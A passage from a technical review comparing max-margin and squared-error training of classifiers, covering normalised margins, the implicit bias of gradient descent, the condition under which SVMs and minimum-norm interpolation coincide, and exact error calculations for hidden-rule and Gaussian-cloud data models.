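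Testing whether training for a larger margin lowers the test error requires an experiment that changes the margin itself. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) did this with squared error in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They gave every input the same length, rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed size after every step, and minimised (f(x) - α·y)², where α is a chosen target. If the loss reaches zero, every training example has a score margin of α, and since the weights have a fixed size, α also sets the normalised margin.

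Contrary to the pattern from 2017, a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits with random labels and α = 100 had larger spectrally normalised margins than one trained with the true labels and α = 1. Test accuracy was 10% for the network trained on random labels and 81% for the one trained on true labels.

Next they trained pairs of networks to nearly the same margins on the same 500 digits, but added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to the training set of one. Test accuracy was 81% without the random labels and 35% with them. A uniform error bound based only on those margins and the weight sizes has to cover the worse network's 65% error, so it can't be much lower for the better network, whose error is 19%.

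In ordinary training, by contrast, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin for two-layer networks trained on 1,000 correctly labelled digits. Farhang and colleagues changed the initial weights, the target α, or the normalised margin directly, and the three accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the target margin divided by the product of the weight sizes. This is good evidence that a larger normalised margin can itself improve a network trained on few labels, at least for small networks on an easy task.

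They explain it with a model of very wide networks with random weights. If such a network fits the training labels, its score on a new input is α·A + σ^L·B, where A is the same for all such networks, B is random, σ is the size of the weights in each layer and L is the number of layers. A larger normalised margin, α/σ^L, makes the random part smaller relative to the shared part. Averaging the scores of many small-margin networks should also reduce the random part, and in their experiments such an average was as accurate as a single large-margin network.

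In this model, the fixed part A is the prediction of minimum-norm interpolation, the limit of squared-error training when there are more features than examples. A large margin therefore brings the network closer to a squared-error solution. Squared-error training can also raise the normalised margin, through a higher target or smaller weights, so neither the model nor the experiment gives a reason to prefer the hinge loss.

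### Margins in the data

García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, base their theory on the distance between the data and the true boundary, not the boundary a network learns. They assume that the share of inputs within a distance ε of the true boundary is at most a constant times ε^κ, so a larger κ means fewer inputs near the boundary. For boundaries of a certain regularity, they prove that a network with three hidden layers, trained with the hinge loss on n examples, has an error that shrinks like n^(-κ/(2+κ)), up to a logarithmic factor. This rate is n^(-1/2) at κ = 2 and n^(-0.9) at κ = 18, and the exponent doesn't get worse as the number of input dimensions grows. Their simulations in 3, 50 and 784 dimensions roughly agree with this rate.

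Whether the condition holds depends on the task, not the loss function. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence*, from the same year, assumes a related gap and uses squared error, so fast learning on well-separated data isn't unique to max-margin training.

### Enlarging margins inside the network

The max-margin last layer of the previous section enlarges the margin only at the end of the network. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues proposed a loss, in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, that asks for a minimum distance to the boundary at the input, at hidden layers, or at both. Finding the exact distance is intractable for a deep network, so they estimate it as

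(correct score - rival score) / (length of the gradient of that difference)

with the gradient taken with respect to the output of the chosen layer. If the score difference is 3 and changes by at most 6 per unit of movement, the estimated distance is 0.5. An example adds to the loss when its estimated distance is below the chosen minimum.

A network can't increase this distance at the input by rescaling its layers, because the input doesn't change. At a hidden layer it can, by doubling that layer's output and halving the next layer's weights. In 2018, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues used the Elsayed quantity as a predictor of the generalisation gap, and it explained 35%, 68% and 74% of the variation in the three groups of networks. Their own summary of the whole distribution explained 89%, 82% and 95% even without normalisation, so most of its advantage probably came from using more than one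 number per layer.

*Large Margin Discriminative Loss for Classification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) adds two terms to cross-entropy. Both act on the features just before the final layer, where the class boundaries are flat and distances to them can be computed exactly. One term pushes the classes away from the boundaries, and the other penalises examples that lie further than a set distance from the centre of their class. Doubling the features would also double the distances within each class, so the second term discourages the network from widening the margin simply by scaling up its features. In the paper's experiments, the method had higher test accuracy than cross-entropy alone.

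Szymanski and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the scaling problem. They argued that a deep network should make its margins more uniform rather than larger, because scaling up the features can raise the margins but can't reduce their relative variation. Their "Halfway" loss divides each example's margin by the largest absolute margin and takes the squared difference from 1/2. This is squared error with a target that scales with the scores, so it still pulls down the margins of the most confident examples.

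The Halfway loss had a lower average test error than cross-entropy in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three image datasets and three architectures with ten runs of each. The exceptions were the smallest architecture on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and some of the differences were small. For the convolutional networks, the error fell from 0.62% to 0.55% on MNIST, from 12.5% to 11.0% on smallNORB (photographs of toys) and from 30.1% to 27.8% on CIFAR-10. These gains came with plentiful labels, since the training sets had between about 19,000 and 55,000 images, and the Halfway loss is closer to squared error than to max-margin training.

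## When do the two objectives produce the same classifier?

A linear classifier with more features than training examples can usually fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. That also depends on the optimisation method, whose preference among them is called its implicit bias. For gradient descent on a linear classifier, this bias is known precisely, so we can work out which classifier each objective produces and when the two are the same. Unless stated otherwise, the classifier has no constant b, so its score is w·x.

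### Where training without a penalty leads

Suppose squared-error training starts with w = 0. Every gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to w, so w is always a weighted sum of training inputs. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, only one such w fits every label exactly. Any other exact fit is w + v, where v·x = 0 for every training input x. Then v is perpendicular to w, and the squared length of w + v is ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w is the shortest exact fit. With a small enough learning rate, training therefore converges to this w, the minimum-norm interpolator. If training starts from other weights, their component perpendicular to all the inputs never changes and stays in the final classifier.

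The logistic loss has no finite minimiser if some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, because 2w then has a lower loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges. After t steps the weight vector is ŵ·log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the max-margin weight vector. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w converges to the max-margin direction, wherever training started.

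The slope of the logistic loss shrinks like e^(-m) for a large score margin m. Suppose two examples have score margins of 1 and 1.5. When the weights are ten times as long, the margins are 10 and 15, and the slope for the first example is e⁵, or about 148, times the slope for the second. When the weights are twenty times as long, the ratio is about 22,000. As the weights keep growing, only the examples with the smallest margins have a noticeable effect on them, as in max-margin training.

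The direction of w approaches the max-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the training loss has fallen like 1/t, but the gap between the two directions has fallen only like 1/log t. Halving the gap that remains after a million steps takes a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, which their main theorem doesn't cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues recommend using the held-out error, not the held-out loss, to decide when to stop.

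The limit also depends on how the classifier includes a constant b and on the choice of optimiser. The constant is usually treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the ordinary max-margin classifier minimises ‖w‖² alone. With one negative example at -1 and one positive example at 9, the ordinary boundary is at 4, but gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches a boundary at 1. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam reached zero training error at a boundary other than the max-margin one.

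### Which losses maximise the margin

An earlier result concerns training with a penalty λ‖w‖² that shrinks towards zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003), looked for a property of the loss that makes the solution approach the max-margin classifier on separable data. Their theorem covers losses C(m) that never rise as the score margin m grows. It asks for a value T, which may be infinite, such that for every ε > 0

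C((1 - ε)t) / C(t) → ∞ as t approaches T from below.

The condition means that near T, an example with a slightly smaller margin has a far larger loss, so the examples with the smallest margins determine the solution. For the logistic loss, T is infinite. At a score margin of 100, reducing the margin by 10% multiplies this loss by about 22,000. The hinge and squared hinge losses satisfy the condition at T = 1, where they reach zero. The loss 1/m does not satisfy it, because reducing the margin by 10% multiplies the loss by only 1.11 at any scale.

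The theorem does not cover squared error, because squared error rises again once the score margin exceeds 1. As the penalty vanishes, the squared-error solution approaches the ordinary least-squares fit or, with more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolating solution. The hinge loss needs the vanishing penalty to reach the max-margin classifier, because without a penalty, training can stop at any classifier that gives every example a score margin of at least 1. The three margin-seeking losses therefore share a limit that can differ from that of squared error, and the remaining question is when the two coincide.

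### The condition for agreement

Minimum-norm interpolation requires a score margin of exactly 1 on every training example, while max-margin training requires a margin of at least 1. They produce the same classifier if the looser constraint doesn't allow a shorter weight vector.

Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between the training inputs, so that its entry in row i and column j is x_i·x_j. Assume again that no input is a weighted sum of the others, which makes K invertible. The interpolating vector is w = β₁x₁ + … + β_n x_n. Its scores on the training examples are Kβ, and these must equal the labels y, so β = K⁻¹y. The two classifiers are identical exactly when

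y_i β_i ≥ 0 for every example i.

To see that this is sufficient, let v be any vector that gives every example a score margin of at least 1. Then w·v is the sum of the products (y_i β_i)(y_i v·x_i). No y_i β_i is negative, so the sum is at least the sum of the y_i β_i, which is ‖w‖². Since w·v is also at most ‖w‖‖v‖, v is at least as long as w, so max-margin training has no shorter vector to choose than the interpolating vector w.

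For the other direction, suppose that y_j β_j is negative for some example j. Because the inputs are linearly independent, there is a vector u with u·x_i = 0 for every other example and y_j(u·x_j) = 1. Adding εu to w, with ε > 0, raises the score margin of example j to 1 + ε and leaves the others at 1, so the max-margin requirements still hold. The squared length changes by 2ε·y_j β_j + ε²‖u‖², which is negative for small ε. So w is not the shortest vector that meets the requirements, and the two classifiers differ.

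Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, proved a version with the strict inequality y_i β_i > 0, because they count an example as a support vector only if it contributes to w. If every example with a score margin of exactly 1 counts as a support vector, y_i β_i may also be zero, and agreement means that all the training examples are support vectors.

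Hsu and colleagues also put the condition in a form that is easier to interpret. Leave out example i, interpolate the others with the shortest possible vector, and let m_i be the score margin this classifier gives to the omitted example. Then

y_i β_i = (1 - m_i) / r_i²

where r_i is the distance from x_i to the nearest weighted sum of the other inputs. The two objectives agree if no m_i is above 1. They differ if the other examples already place some example beyond its target, because squared error then has to pull its score back down.

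### Two examples where the classifiers differ

For a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative example at (-2, -1), the inner-product matrix K has 1 and 5 on the diagonal and -2 off it. Its inverse has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), so β = (3, 1). Multiplying each coefficient by its label gives 3 and -1, so the condition fails for the negative example.

Interpolation gives w = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(-2, -1) = (1, -1). The scores are 1 and -1, as required, and both examples are 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the boundary. The max-margin vector is (1, 0), with scores of 1 and -2 and a margin of 1. The positive example alone would produce the same vector. Squared error requires the negative example's score to be -1 instead of -2, which tilts the boundary by 45 degrees. For new inputs in a random direction from the origin, the two classifiers disagree a quarter of the time.

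If the negative example is at (-0.5, -1) instead, fitting either example alone gives the other a score margin below 1 (0.5 and 0.4), so both objectives choose w = (1, 0.5).

### A weight penalty makes agreement more likely

A similar condition holds when both objectives have a penalty. Minimising the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖² gives coefficients β = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. Each training example then falls short of its target by 1 - m_i = λ·y_i β_i, where m_i is its score margin. Squared error and the squared hinge loss differ only above a score margin of 1, so minimising the squared hinge loss with the same penalty gives the same classifier if no training example has a margin above 1 in this solution.

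In the example with (1, 0) and (-2, -1), the two objectives agree for any λ of 1 or more. At λ = 1 both give w = (0.5, 0), with score margins of 0.5 and 1. They agree on any dataset once the penalty is strong enough, because a large λ makes K + λI close to a multiple of I, and β then has the same signs as the labels. In the limit of a very strong penalty, the ordinary hinge loss also gives the same boundary, because both weight vectors then point along the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels. Such a strong penalty may be far from the one that gives the lowest test error.

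### Why few examples and many features favour agreement

Without a penalty, whether the two objectives agree depends on how close to perpendicular the training inputs are to one another. If they are exactly perpendicular, K is diagonal, so each example's coefficient in β has the same sign as its label, and the two objectives always agree. Random inputs with many features are almost perpendicular.

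Suppose that each input has d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and that the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Each input has a squared length of about d. When d is much larger than n, interpolating the other examples therefore gives roughly the sum of y·x divided by d, whose squared length is about n/d. Its score on the omitted example is a random number with standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so all of them are below 1 if

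d > 2n ln n.

Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved that this threshold is sharp in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. As n grows, the probability that the two classifiers agree tends to 1 just above the threshold and to 0 just below it. In their simulations, with 400 random datasets per setting, the switch happened in the same place for six distributions, including discrete and heavy-tailed ones. They also proved that for a broad class of independent features, d must grow like n log n for the classifiers to agree, so a fixed number of features per example isn't enough as n grows.

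Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) gave the first guarantee that the two objectives produce the same classifier, in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. It holds with probability at least 1 - 2/n when d > 10n ln n + n - 1.

| Training examples n | Sharp threshold, 2n ln n | Guarantee of Muthukumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 921 | 4,704 |
| 1,000 | 13,816 | 70,077 |
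| 10,000 | 184,207 | 931,033 |

A final layer with 4,096 features of this kind would reach the threshold at about 350 examples. The guarantee also holds with 89 or fewer examples, though the probability it guarantees is low when there are very few. With 10,000 examples, the two objectives would almost never produce exactly the same classifier.

A single training example beyond the margin is enough to make the two classifiers differ. Hsu and colleagues quote an older formula by Arnaud Buhot and Mirta Gordon for the typical share of training examples that are support vectors when d is much larger than n. With ten features per example, the formula gives about 99.8%. For 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, which is below the threshold in the table, only about two examples would lie beyond the margin, so the two classifiers should be very similar.

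### When some features are much stronger than others

Features of real data rarely have equal variances. Hsu and colleagues replace d with an effective dimension, the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance. If the effective dimension is well above n log n, and a second, larger measure of dimension is well above n, the two objectives very likely produce the same classifier when the features are independent. With 4,096 features of equal variance, the effective dimension is 4,096. If one feature has 100 times the variance of each of the others, it falls to 42.

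Muthukumar and colleagues classified 32 points on a line using more than 16,000 sine and cosine features. They kept the number of features fixed and varied how quickly the strength of the features fell with frequency, which changed the effective dimension. When the effective dimension was 21.6, all 32 examples were support vectors and the two objectives produced identical functions. When it was 2.2, only 18 were support vectors, and the functions visibly differed in the plot, which Hsu and colleagues analyse further. The first case shows that the functions can agree even when the effective dimension is far below n log n (here about 111), so the n log n condition is sufficient but not necessary.

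Sines and cosines of a single number are strongly dependent on each other, and so are the features of most kernels (functions that compute inner products in a high-dimensional feature space). Kaushik and colleagues extended the theory to such features. They set conditions on how the variance is spread over the feature directions and assume that the probability of each label depends only on the strongest directions. In their main example, a few strong features carry the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise. For dependent, bounded features, the two objectives are certain to produce the same classifier in the limit if the total number of features grows faster than n³, where n is the number of examples, and the number and strength of the strong features meet further conditions. For 100 examples, n³ is a million, so the result applies mainly to kernels with very many features.

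The earlier proofs needed all of K to be close to a multiple of I, which rules out any direction strong enough for the classifier to learn well from it in the usual sense. For independent features, Kaushik and colleagues need only the part of K that comes from the weak features to have this form. They found that the two classifiers agree in cases where interpolation recovers the true label probabilities as n grows.

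### What this means for few labels

For a linear classifier on fixed features, the choice of loss is most likely to make no difference when there are few labelled examples, which is the case Xiao and Zhu had in mind. Removing labelled examples makes it easier for the remaining feature vectors to be nearly perpendicular. When they are, max-margin training interpolates the labels just as squared-error training does. The two classifiers are then the same, so Xiao and Zhu's claim can't be right in this regime.

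In the weak-signal example from the previous section, max-margin training and minimum-norm interpolation give practically the same boundary as the sum of y_i x_i, which was almost never wrong on new examples. This is because K is close to I + 0.005yyᵀ, where I comes from the noise and the second term from the signal. That makes β close to y/1.5, so all 100 values of y_i β_i are positive.

Classical margin theory is of little use when the two objectives produce the same classifier. Every training example is then at the same distance, 1/‖w‖, from the boundary. Hsu and colleagues show that in their high-dimensional settings the usual margin bound is at least 1/2, even before its constants are included, and using the whole distribution of margins doesn't help because all the margins are equal. Yet Muthukumar and colleagues found settings of this kind where the shared classifier's error tends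 to zero as n grows, if a small number of strong features carry the signal. In some of these settings, the classifier's raw scores have the right signs even though they are useless as numerical predictions.

The two objectives can produce different classifiers even when there are few labels. In the example of four points on a line, which had only one feature, they disagreed about a training example. Features from a trained network can also have a small effective dimension, because a few directions dominate. Someone fitting a final layer to frozen features can check whether the objectives agree by computing K⁻¹y, which for 100 labels requires inverting a 100 × 100 matrix. If the signs of all its entries match the labels, the two losses without a penalty give the same classifier on those features, so there is no reason to compare them. If some signs don't match, the classifiers differ, and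 which is more accurate depends on the data distribution.

These results also depend on measuring w by its Euclidean length. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that agreement requires far more features than n log n if training instead minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many weights to zero. Their experiments couldn't rule out that the required number grows exponentially with n.

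### What is not proved for trained deep networks

Some of the logistic-loss theory also applies to networks. If the features stop changing during training and separate the classes, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to the last layer. It also applies when training adjusts only one layer of a ReLU network, if the loss goes to zero and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off.

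Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks whose layers are all trained together. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. They divide the smallest score margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all the weights, to get a normalised margin. Once the training loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases.

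The normalised margin can grow extremely slowly. On MNIST with a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018 for their network after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Lyu and Li also proved that any direction the weights settle on satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the largest possible margin. For a deep network they are only necessary, as a zero slope is for a peak, so training can satisfy them without reaching the largest margin. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks that aren't homogeneous, including some with residual connections, for the exponential loss e^(-m). The normalised margin increases nearly all the time, and the limit again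 satisfies KKT conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two other optimisers, with margins that depend on how one measures the size of the weights. It too relies on KKT conditions and does not prove that the margin is the largest possible.

Less is known about squared error. Sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights behave almost like linear models during training, so the theory of minimum-norm interpolation applies approximately. Outside that regime, the result can depend on the starting weights. Soudry and colleagues describe a two-layer network without non-linear functions in which the limit of training depends on the starting weights under squared error but not under the exponential loss.

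None of these theorems shows that a deep network trained with squared error ends up with the same classifier as one trained for a margin. The condition on K⁻¹y applies to two classifiers that use the same inner products. Lyu and Li showed that the limit of logistic training is a max-margin classifier for a kernel, but that kernel comes from the gradients of the trained network's score with respect to its weights. A network trained with squared error learns different weights, so it generally has different features and a different kernel. The two networks could therefore make different predictions on new inputs even if every example were a support vector in both.

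## Which objective has the lower error when the data distribution is known exactly?

When the two objectives produce different classifiers, which one is more accurate depends on the data distribution. If we choose the distribution ourselves, we can calculate each classifier's error instead of bounding it. Two such calculations gave opposite rankings.

### What unlimited data settles

With two classes, unlimited data and a family of classifiers rich enough to contain the ideal scores, squared error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss all reach the lowest possible error, because their ideal scores have the same sign. Any difference between the objectives must come from a limited sample or from a family that is too small. More data doesn't help when the family is too small. For example, the least-squares boundary for the four points on a line would stay at 2.5 even with a million copies of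 each point.

With more than two classes, minimizing the usual hinge loss is no longer guaranteed to pick the most probable class when no class has a probability of at least one half. Squared error keeps this guarantee because its ideal scores are the class probabilities. Nowak-Vila and colleagues list two other multiclass hinge losses that keep it, one by Lee, Lin and Wahba and one called simplex coding. They add a third, which has the form of the usual loss but restricts the maximum inside it. They also show that the usual loss leads to the best prediction when the classes lie on a scale, such as star ratings, and the penalty for a mistake is the distance between the predicted and true ratings.

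The rest of this section is about two classes and limited data.

### A hidden rule without noise

*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs made of d independent, normally distributed numbers. A hidden weight vector w* labels each input x by the sign of w*·x, without noise. A linear classifier learns from n labelled inputs, and the theory gives its exact error as n and d grow with n/d fixed. Simulations with d = 1,000 matched the theory almost perfectly.

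The error equals the angle between the learned weight vector and w* divided by 180 degrees, because two boundaries through the origin disagree on that share of inputs. An angle of 18 degrees therefore gives an error of 10%. The Bayes error is zero here, because the hidden rule classifies every input correctly. The useful benchmark is the lowest average error that any training method can reach with n examples, which Aubin and colleagues call Bayes-optimal.

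Without a penalty, the test error of squared-error training rises to 50% as the number of examples n approaches the dimension d. A penalty removes this peak, and the best penalty is λ ≈ 0.571 at every sample size. The best linear fit to labels of +1 and -1 explains 2/π, or about 64%, of their variance. The remaining 36% acts like noise, even though the labels are noiseless, and the best penalty equals the ratio of this unexplained variance to the explained variance.

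This artificial noise also slows learning. For large n/d the errors are approximately:

- tuned squared error: 0.2405/√(n/d)
- max-margin: 0.500/(n/d)
- Bayes-optimal: 0.4417/(n/d)

At 100 examples per dimension, these formulas give 2.4%, 0.50% and 0.44%. The logistic loss with a tuned penalty has a still lower error, about 0.00001 above the Bayes-optimal error. The tuned hinge loss has a slightly lower error than the max-margin classifier that allows no training errors. For both losses, the fast rate holds only if the penalty shrinks as n/d grows.

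Aubin and colleagues point out that margin bounds predict none of this. The bounds they consider shrink like 1/√(n/d) at best, and the one that uses the measured margin eventually grows with more data, because new examples land closer to the boundary and shrink the margin. They conclude that guarantees covering all classifiers at once can't explain the fast rate. That seems too strong, because Vapnik's bound with no training errors, from the second section, also covers all classifiers at once and shrinks almost as fast as d/n. However, his bound is loose, allowing an error of 25% at 100 examples per dimension.

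### Two overlapping clouds

*High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2020; first posted in 2019) reached the opposite ranking with a different data distribution. Mai and Liao draw the label first, then draw the input from a normal distribution centred at μ for positive examples and -μ for negative ones, with the same spread. The two distributions overlap, so some inputs have uncertain labels and even the best classifier makes mistakes.

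Squared error with a tuned penalty provably has an error at least as low as that of any other loss covered by the proof with its own tuned penalty. This holds for every ratio n/d and every centre and spread. When n is larger than d, squared error is also the best choice without a penalty, and no weighted combination of classifiers trained with other losses improves on it.

The theorem covers only convex losses that are three times differentiable and curved everywhere. The logistic loss qualifies, but the hinge loss doesn't, since it has a kink at a score margin of 1 and is straight on both sides. Mai and Liao note that their error formula still makes sense for such losses, and that the hinge loss can be approximated by a sequence of smooth ones. If none of the smooth losses beats squared error, their limit shouldn't either. This argument is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

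The proof depends on how much each example influences the trained weights. With a penalty, the trained weight vector is a sum of the vectors y·x, each multiplied by the steepness of the loss at that example. In this model, every y·x equals μ plus random noise, so averaging many of them gives an estimate of μ. The estimate is least noisy when all the examples count equally.

If the clouds are spherical, equal influence is the ideal. A very strong penalty achieves it, because all scores are then close to zero, where every example has the same steepness. The resulting rule just compares an input with the two class averages, and its error is

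Q(‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n))

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds z, and each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. The hinge loss leads to the same rule when its penalty is strong enough. For spherical clouds, then, a soft margin with a well-chosen penalty ties with squared error, and only the max-margin classifier that allows no training errors does worse.

When the data clouds are stretched, a strong penalty tilts the boundary away from the ideal direction, so the best penalty is usually finite and balances this tilt against noise. Mai and Liao compared losses at equal tilt and found that squared error has the least noise, because its slope changes linearly with the score.

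### The two error curves

Solving both papers' equations gives the errors below, in percent. The two clouds are spherical with ‖μ‖² = 2, so the Bayes error is 7.9%.

| Examples per dimension, n/d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule: Bayes-optimal | 42.0 | 32.2 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Hidden rule: tuned squared error | 42.0 | 32.3 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| Hidden rule: max-margin, no training errors | 42.0 | 32.9 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
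| Two clouds: tuned squared error | 28.2 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| Two clouds: max-margin, no training errors | 29.2 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

Under the hidden rule, tuned squared error matches or slightly beats the max-margin classifier up to two examples per dimension (n/d = 2), and at n/d = 0.5 it is within 0.1 points of the lowest error any method can achieve. Max-margin training does better only with more examples, leading by 1.9 points at n/d = 5. Xiao and Zhu claimed the opposite, that max-margin training has the advantage when labels are scarce.

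In the two-cloud model, squared-error training has the lower error throughout. The gap is one point at n/d = 0.1 (0.1 examples per dimension), where the two classifiers are nearly the same because almost all examples are support vectors. It grows to 4.5 points at n/d = 0.5 and 6.4 at n/d = 5. At n/d = 1, 54% of the examples are support vectors, and their influence is unequal, so the max-margin classifier is as noisy as an equal average of 35% of the data. At n/d = 5, that share is 11%, so max-margin training wastes most of the extra labels.

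The max-margin rows are for the original method, which allows no training errors. Tuning a soft margin would barely change the hidden-rule figures, but it would remove the gap in the two-cloud rows because the clouds are spherical. With more than six or seven examples per dimension, no linear classifier can fit all the labels because the clouds overlap, so a soft margin is necessary.

### Why the ranking reverses

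The rankings differ because a distant, easy example is informative in one model and nearly useless in the other.

Under a hidden rule, any reasonable classifier would already predict the label of an example far from the boundary, so only examples near the boundary help much to locate it. In the two-cloud model, the boundary is halfway between two centres. An example near the boundary is an unusual member of its cloud, but every example helps to locate its cloud's centre, wherever it falls.

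A one-dimensional version shows how large the effect is. In the hidden-rule case, examples are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, with the true boundary in the middle. In the two-cloud case, examples are normally distributed around -5 and 5 with standard deviation 1, so the true boundary is at 0. We can estimate either boundary by the midpoint between the two nearest examples of opposite classes, as max-margin training does, or by the midpoint between the two class averages. The table gives the typical error (standard deviation) of each estimate.

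| | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule: nearest examples | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| Hidden rule: class averages | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Two clouds: nearest examples | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Two clouds: class averages | 0.10 | 0.010 |

When a hidden rule determines the labels, a hundred times more data reduces the error of the nearest-example estimate a hundredfold and that of the averages tenfold. When the data form two clouds, the error of the averages again falls tenfold, but the nearest-example estimate hardly improves because it depends on the two most extreme examples, which remain erratic.

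(The class averages work for the hidden rule only because its boundary is in the middle of the interval. If it were at 0.3, the midpoint of the averages would be 0.4, however many examples there were.)

Neither objective has the lower error in general. Aubin and colleagues constructed a loss and a penalty that reach the Bayes-optimal error for a hidden rule of known form, and the best loss changes with the amount of data. The lesson from comparing class averages also applies to squared error, because both methods give weight to the easy examples, although they aren't the same method.

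### Label noise

The hidden rule in Aubin and colleagues' model never mislabels an example, which affects the ranking. Mai and Liao cite related work by Taheri and colleagues, who also studied inputs with no cluster structure and found that squared error was not the best loss in general. It was approximately the best when the label probability followed a logistic curve, rising smoothly from 0 to 1 across the boundary. Examples near the boundary then have labels close to coin flips, so they no longer show exactly where the boundary lies.

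Mislabelled examples hurt the strict max-margin classifier more than the class-average rule. Suppose 10% of the training labels are flipped at random in the two-cloud model, with one example per dimension and the same centres as before. The same kind of calculation shows that the error of the class-average rule rises from 12.4% to 14.5%, while the error of the max-margin classifier rises from 18.2% to 28.0%. With this many dimensions, the max-margin classifier can still fit every label, and the wrong ones have a large influence on the boundary because they are hard to fit. A soft margin with a strong penalty avoids this, as it did for the single stray example in the first section.

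### Clouds that aren't normally distributed

Squared error is also optimal for many data distributions that aren't normal, provided that the difference between the classes is spread thinly over many directions. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, found that it can be suboptimal when a few directions contain all the information about the class.

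In that model, each input is a mixture of independent factors, only a few of which are related to the label. Squared-error training depends only on the average and spread of these factors, so two datasets that match in both lead to equally good classifiers on any given test set, even if the distributions of their informative factors have very different shapes. Other losses can make use of the shape.

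One experiment had 800 examples, 200 dimensions and two informative factors. The first factor equals 1.5 times the label, plus or minus 1 with equal probability. It is 0.5 or 2.5 for a positive example and -0.5 or -2.5 for a negative one, so its sign always gives the correct label. The second factor equals 0.5 times the label plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and is much less reliable.

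A classifier that used only the first factor would never be wrong. Squared error, even with unlimited data, gives the second factor a third of the weight of the first. When the first factor is 0.5, a positive example is misclassified if the noise in the second falls below -2. Such errors affect 1.1% of all examples. In the experiment, the logistic loss was more accurate than squared error when both had tuned penalties. When Mai and Liao replaced the plus-or-minus noise with normal noise of the same variance, the logistic loss no longer had an advantage.

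The assumptions of the 2024 paper again exclude the hinge loss but allow the squared hinge loss, and a plot confirms that the squared hinge loss responds to the shape of the informative factors. The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of the squared hinge loss with that of squared error, so it doesn't show which of the two objectives is more accurate for such data.

### Which model is closer to real data?

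In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) extended the exact error formulas to any number of normally distributed clouds, each with its own spread, and to a wide range of convex losses. They then estimated the centres and spreads from real datasets and predicted how the error would fall as labels were added. For several two-class tasks, the predictions closely matched the measured errors.

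In earlier work, a model with a hidden rule and normally distributed inputs predicted the results of squared-error training on real data, but not those of logistic classification. Another reason to prefer the cloud model for a network's last layer is that, late in cross-entropy training, the features of the training examples tend to collapse into well-separated clusters, one per class.

This only weakly favours the model in which squared error does well. A cloud model can predict the error of a given loss accurately and still rank two losses wrongly if their errors differ by less than a percentage point. Features of new examples may also form looser clusters than those of the training examples, and the 2024 result shows that cluster shape can matter.

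### Convergence rates for neural networks

No exact error formulas of this kind exist for deep networks that learn their own features. Theorists instead bound how fast the excess error (test error minus Bayes error) shrinks as n grows.

In such proofs, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess hinge loss, which is one reason García and Petersen chose the hinge loss. The bound for squared error is weaker. Let g be the ideal score of an input, which is its average label when labels are +1 or −1, and let f be the network's score. Predicting the wrong class for that input adds |g| to its error rate. For example, if 80% of the labels are positive, g is 0.6 and the error rate rises from 20% to 80%. A wrong prediction also means that f and g have opposite signs, so they differ by at least |g|. The excess error is therefore at most the average distance between f and g, which is at most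 the square root of the excess squared error. An excess squared error of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess error is at most 10%.

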